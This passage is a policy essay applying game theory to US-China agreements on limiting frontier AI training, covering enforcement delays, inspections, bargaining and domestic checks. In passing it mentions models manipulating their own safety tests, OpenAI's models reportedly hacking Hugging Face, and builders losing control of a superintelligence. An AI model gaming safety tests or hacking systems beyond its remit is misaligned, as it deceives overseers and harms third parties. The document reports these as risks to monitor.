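If each side would answer a violation by abandoning restraint permanently, mutual restraint can hold when δ^k is at least (T − R)/(T − P). Here k is the number of periods before the other side responds, δ is the weight each side gives the next period relative to the current one, and T, R and P are the payoffs per period for violating alone, mutual restraint and mutual violation. Axelrod used T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, which makes the threshold 0.5. If δ is 0.9, restraint survives a delay of six periods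 (0.9^6 is 0.53) but not seven (0.9^7 is 0.48). If T is 50, the threshold rises to 0.96 and restraint fails even when the other side responds after one period.

| Payoff for cheating alone (T) | Longest delay that restraint survives, δ = 0.9 | Longest delay, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 periods | 68 periods |
| 10 | 2 periods | 25 periods |
| 20 | 1 period | 11 periods |
| 50 | None | 4 periods |

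Patience helps a great deal, but δ also includes the chance that there will be a next period. If a government thinks that each year brings a 10 per cent chance of the agreement collapsing for an unrelated reason, such as a crisis over Taiwan, its yearly δ cannot exceed 0.9 however patient it is. A government that expects the AI contest to end within a few years has even less future cooperation to protect.

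The model also assumes that a cheater's payoff falls back to P once the other side responds. That would not happen if the cheater had already finished a system that let it dominate its rival, so the response has to come within the breakout time. If a single training run could settle the contest, the situation is closer to the one-shot deterrence condition than to the repeated game, which assumes many runs with no decisive one.

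### Would the other side really resume?

Resuming training would bring back the danger the agreement was meant to avoid, so the injured government might prefer to tolerate the violation. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models when it would respond. A state that keeps waiting after discovering cheating saves money and keeps the risk of catastrophe lower, but gives up its share of control over the future. Gan assumes a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if one state races and 40 per cent if both do. With those figures and Gan's other assumptions, resuming is worth 1.0 to the injured state and waiting only 0.6, so its threat to resume is believable.

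With the other numbers unchanged, resuming is no longer worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe in a two-sided race passes about 53 per cent. Cheating alone would still be worthwhile, because its risk of catastrophe in the model is only 20 per cent. A rival might therefore be more likely to cheat against a government known to be very afraid of a race. That government would need another response, such as a chip cutoff, that did not require it to race.

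Gan's main result is that if both countries pause but keep buying chips, a secret project can catch up faster the later it starts. In the base case, the country that is behind trails by six months and would need twelve to catch a leader that had paused, because it makes most of its progress by copying and has less to copy as the gap closes. With both countries' computing power doubling every six months, a secret project that began two years into the pause would catch up in under six months, though the visible gap between the two countries had not changed.

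Inspectors would then have less time to find a secret project, and both governments would have to pay for closer monitoring. The agreement fails when the monitoring costs more than either country gains from the pause.

| Assumptions | Last month in which both countries would keep the pause |
|---|---|
| Base case | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The pause never starts |
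| Restarting training takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides also do an agreed amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| The country behind has as much computing power as the leader | The pause never starts |

Gan chose the values of the stakes for illustration, so the dates mean little, but the direction of the trend is more useful. If an agreement limited training but not chip production, the limit would become harder to keep every year, so an agreement meant to last a decade would probably also have to restrict new chips. An agreement would also be harder to sustain between near-equals, who could overtake each other quickly. The chip controls that keep China behind may therefore make a pause easier to police, though they also make China less willing to sign one.

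In Gan's base case, inspectors need only a 32 per cent chance of finding a secret project within the year to deter cheating at the start. Cheating alone is worth 3.2 and mutual restraint 2.5, so the gain from cheating is small next to the loss if the other side resumes. The chance inspectors need is (T − R)/(T − P), the same ratio as in the repeated game. Here T is the payoff from cheating alone, R the payoff from mutual restraint and P the payoff when both sides resume. If T were 50, R 3 and P 1, inspectors would have to catch 96 per cent of violations in time.

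### Agreeing on the terms

Two governments cannot enforce a limit until they have agreed on one. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models both problems together. Two states first hold out for the version of a deal that suits each of them better, then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the terms they settled on. The longer they expect the deal to last, the easier it is to enforce, but the more each stands to gain by holding out for better terms. With one set of numbers, states that discount the future by 10 per cent a year take an average of a year to agree in the slowest equilibrium. At 2 per cent, the same formula gives five years.

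The United States and China would both have strong reason to hold out for better terms. A ceiling signed now would preserve the American lead in computing power, so Beijing would want terms that let it catch up first. The delay could be harmful, since both would go on racing while they bargained.

Lopsided terms would also be harder to enforce, because the state with the worse deal has more reason to cheat. If the two sides in the earlier example split the gains from restraint 4 to 2 instead of 3 to 3, the state that got 2 would keep the limit only if the other responded within two periods rather than six. Fearon finds that a state will accept a worse deal if having no deal would hurt it more. Throttling China's chip supply would rely on this effect, but the deal would become less stable as China's own chip industry improved.

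Governments that expect a deal to be unenforceable have little reason to bargain seriously, so easy agreements are over-represented among those that states sign. Downs and colleagues made a similar argument about compliance. Fearon predicts that governments facing an unenforceable deal will discuss how to make monitoring work, sign something vague for political purposes, or not negotiate at all. The three Trump-Xi summits of 2026 fit the second description fairly well.

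### The transparency problem

A quick response requires each government to see a good deal of what the other is doing. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections that prove a state is complying can also reveal its weaknesses. In its formal model, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspectors learned whether a state was cheating but nothing else of military value. The repeated game leads to the same conclusion when k is zero, because the left side is then 1 and the right side is always smaller.

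Real inspectors learn about more than compliance. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections. The office that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams while trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof that Iraq had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

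Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They did not limit armies or air forces, because that would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections partly because it did not want France to discover how low British military stocks were, which the head of its navy ministry called the "bareness of the cupboard".

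The INF Treaty shows that better inspection methods can help states verify limits while protecting their secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most secret factories. Under the final treaty, American inspectors monitored one Soviet missile plant, where a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

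Inspectors checking compliance with a compute limit would enter buildings that may hold unreleased models, secret training methods and military systems. They would also learn exactly where a country's chips were, which a rival would need to know to attack them. A government that had threatened to bomb illegal data centres would find it harder to persuade its rival to provide a list of its data centres. Threats of force could therefore undermine the inspections that a self-enforcing agreement needs.

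According to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), two features of a technology determine how bad this problem is. Inspectors need more access if its military and civilian uses look alike, and that access reveals more if a country's economy and armed forces both depend on it. AI in general has both features.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) think that a superintelligence project would be easier to inspect than AI in general, because it would need the largest data centres, which a state could keep separate from those that serve its military. They concede that training spread over many sites, or much more efficient algorithms, would weaken this argument. Since the same chips can both train and run models, the agreement would probably have to require this separation.

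Even the best access involves a hard trade between catching violations and protecting secrets. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "whole-lab inspections", in which human auditors would monitor everything a frontier developer does. This would catch forbidden research and training, and might reduce k to weeks. It would also show a rival's auditors how to build the leading models, which American companies would fiercely resist. A narrower system, like the sensor at the Soviet plant, would report only the number of chips and the total FLOP of each run. It would miss better algorithms but reveal much less. Coe and Vaynman also suggest using a neutral inspector, if both sides can find one they trust.

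### When the prize is dangerous to its owner

If a state that built a superintelligence would probably lose control of it, cheating alone might be worth less than mutual restraint. T would then be below R, the right side of the condition would be negative, and restraint would hold however long the delay, without either government needing to threaten the other.

Two governments that agree on the odds of a catastrophe could still disagree about whether to cheat, because the probability needed to deter each one depends on how bad it thinks the catastrophe would be. Suppose a government values successful cheating at 50, mutual restraint at 3, and a catastrophe at −100. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of catastrophe passes about 31 per cent. If the government values the catastrophe at −1,000 because everyone would die, the threshold falls to about 4.5 per cent.

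Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence undermines itself. Its supporters assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. To give that advantage, the system would also have to improve so suddenly that its builder would be likely to lose control of it, and anyone who did control it could overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to winning alone but would race if it expected the other to.

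They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 each if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. Even quite poor verification could therefore be enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 paper by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium.

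The weak point is the payoff of 0 for holding back alone. Katzke and Futerman assume that states treat being at a rival's mercy as the worst thing that can happen to them, which should make holding back alone far worse than a race. If the payoff is −100 instead, a state needs to be about 93 per cent sure that the other will hold back before it does so itself. In their own example, too, American leaders would go ahead if they put the risk of losing control of their own system at 10 per cent and the chance that China would build one anyway at 20 per cent. Shared danger makes an agreement more attractive, but each side would still need good evidence that the other was keeping it.

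A more dangerous race can also make restraint easier to sustain. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. In the repeated game, that added risk would lower P. With T at 50, restraint fails at any delay when P is 1, but it survives a delay of two periods when P is −10 and seven when P is −50. Leaders who believe they could control a superintelligence might therefore still keep to a limit if they feared what a race would do to relations between nuclear powers.

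### What the two governments seem to believe

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, argues in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the two countries need mutual self-interest, not trust. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI system that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The think tank adds that Beijing probably worries more about a model from a hurried American company than about its own developers, whom it believes it can control.

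This gives China a motive to restrain the United States, but not necessarily itself. T falls below R only for a government that fears its own system. A Chinese leader who trusted Chinese laboratories and distrusted American ones would want a limit but might still cheat on it.

Some Chinese scientists fear the technology itself. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and other leading Chinese researchers met Western colleagues in Beijing and signed a joint statement calling for a ban on any AI system that could copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Their government has been more guarded. In September 2026, its foreign ministry dismissed American executives' calls to slow down as "fearmongering". Before the Washington summit, the state broadcaster CCTV asked for talks to separate "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and demanded that Washington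 first show that any rules would bind American companies. Those conditions suggest that the government suspects a slowdown would mainly be a way to contain China, but they leave room for an agreement about dangers that both sides recognise.

American officials usually blame China for the lack of a pause. "We can't pause," Bessent said on 8 September. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A government in a trust dilemma, willing to pause if China did, would give this reason, but so would one in a prisoner's dilemma that wanted to race anyway. Only a Chinese offer to stop would show which it is. Trump's remark that "whoever wins with AI wins" points towards the prisoner's dilemma.

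In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), who used to run Israel's agency against money laundering, suggests that the U.S. and China avoid the question of how fast AI should advance and agree on warning signs and on what each would stop doing when they appeared. The signs include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models trying to manipulate their own safety tests, and unusual jumps in computing use. The agreement is meant to make cheating detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that complying is the rational choice. It might attract a government that thinks the danger is still years away, since it would give up nothing for now. But most of the signs are as vague as MAIM's red line, and every month of argument over whether one had appeared would add to k.

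### Distrust and money

Most commentators expected little from the September summit. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, a commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis, saw little hope of a deal. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, also thought a sweeping slowdown unlikely, but saw an opening for cooperation on the worst risks. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) cautioned against both relying on the two presidents and ruling them out.

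Anton Leicht and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment gave more specific reasons for doubt in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026). Leicht points out that the companies have not agreed on what slowing down would mean, that Trump has shown no interest, and that Congress is unlikely to act in time. If a single major developer refused to join, almost as much risk would remain as before, and some argue that the president could use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating. Singer thinks Beijing's hostility reflects geopolitics and could change if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Fear of that risk would lower T for China.

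Financial incentives, however, work against restraint. About 40 per cent of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and a record third of Americans' wealth is in those same shares, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A president who agreed to a strict limit could cause a crash, which lowers R for the United States. Once share prices had fallen, that loss would be in the past, but breaking the limit would still offer the prospect of a market boom, so investors would keep pressing the government to cheat or withdraw.

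Governments that value an agreement may also be slow to enforce it. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) argues that Washington is usually "loath to call out" violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The institute is sceptical of arms control in general, but the delays over the 9M729 missile and the Soviet biological weapons programme fit its account. In the repeated game, this reluctance lengthens the delay k, so the agreement a government most wants to save may be the easiest for its rival to break.

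### Pressure from inside

Domestic opponents can sometimes hold a great power to an agreement when foreign governments cannot. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the ABM Treaty that would have allowed more testing of space-based missile defences. Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee from 1987, argued that the Senate had approved the treaty on a stricter reading. In late 1987 Congress refused to fund tests that broke the stricter version, so the Soviet Union did not have to punish anyone. Congress could do this because the tests needed public money. Private companies pay for most large AI training runs, so Congress would have to pass a law to stop them.

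American courts could enforce a compute limit against companies if Congress had written it into law. Without such a law, they might do little. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexicans on death row, and President George W. Bush ordered state courts to comply. The Supreme Court decided in 2008 that neither the ruling nor the president's order bound Texas, which executed one of the men, José Medellín, that August. Courts have also declined to stop presidents from leaving treaties. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit by members of Congress after President Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, and in 2002 a federal judge dismissed a similar lawsuit over the ABM Treaty.

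Domestic pressure is better at exposing a secret violation than at preventing a government from openly leaving an agreement. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in 2026 asking the US government to support international efforts to pace AI development, the Center for American Progress reports. Some of them would presumably report a forbidden training run. State attorneys general have opened investigations of OpenAI after its models hacked another company, Hugging Face. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers from January 2028. None of these measures enforces an international limit, but each would make it harder for an American company to break one in secret. Voters could also punish a president for a violation, though they might reward one who claimed to be beating China.

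China has few equivalent domestic checks on its leaders. Its legislature approves what the Communist Party leadership proposes, its courts answer to the party, and an engineer who exposed a secret government project would face prison. Scientists such as Yao can advise the leadership but cannot overrule it. But Beijing can control its companies quickly. In November 2020 regulators halted the $37 billion share offering of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. If Chinese leaders wanted to comply with a compute limit, their companies would probably obey sooner than American ones, which could lobby Congress and sue.

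Changes of leadership can also make an agreement possible. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Jane Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty caused by leadership transitions or social unrest can enable arms control between adversaries. Gorbachev's rise is the obvious Cold War example. The United States will have a new president in January 2029, who might want a limit that Trump did not, or abandon one that Trump had signed.

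These differences affect how much inspection each country would need. Even without inspectors, Beijing would learn a lot about American training runs from the press, lawsuits and departing employees. Washington would learn much less about Chinese ones, so it would ask for more access than China needed in return. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be most threatening to closed states, which have more to hide. China would therefore have to accept more intrusive inspections than the United States, despite having more reason to refuse them.
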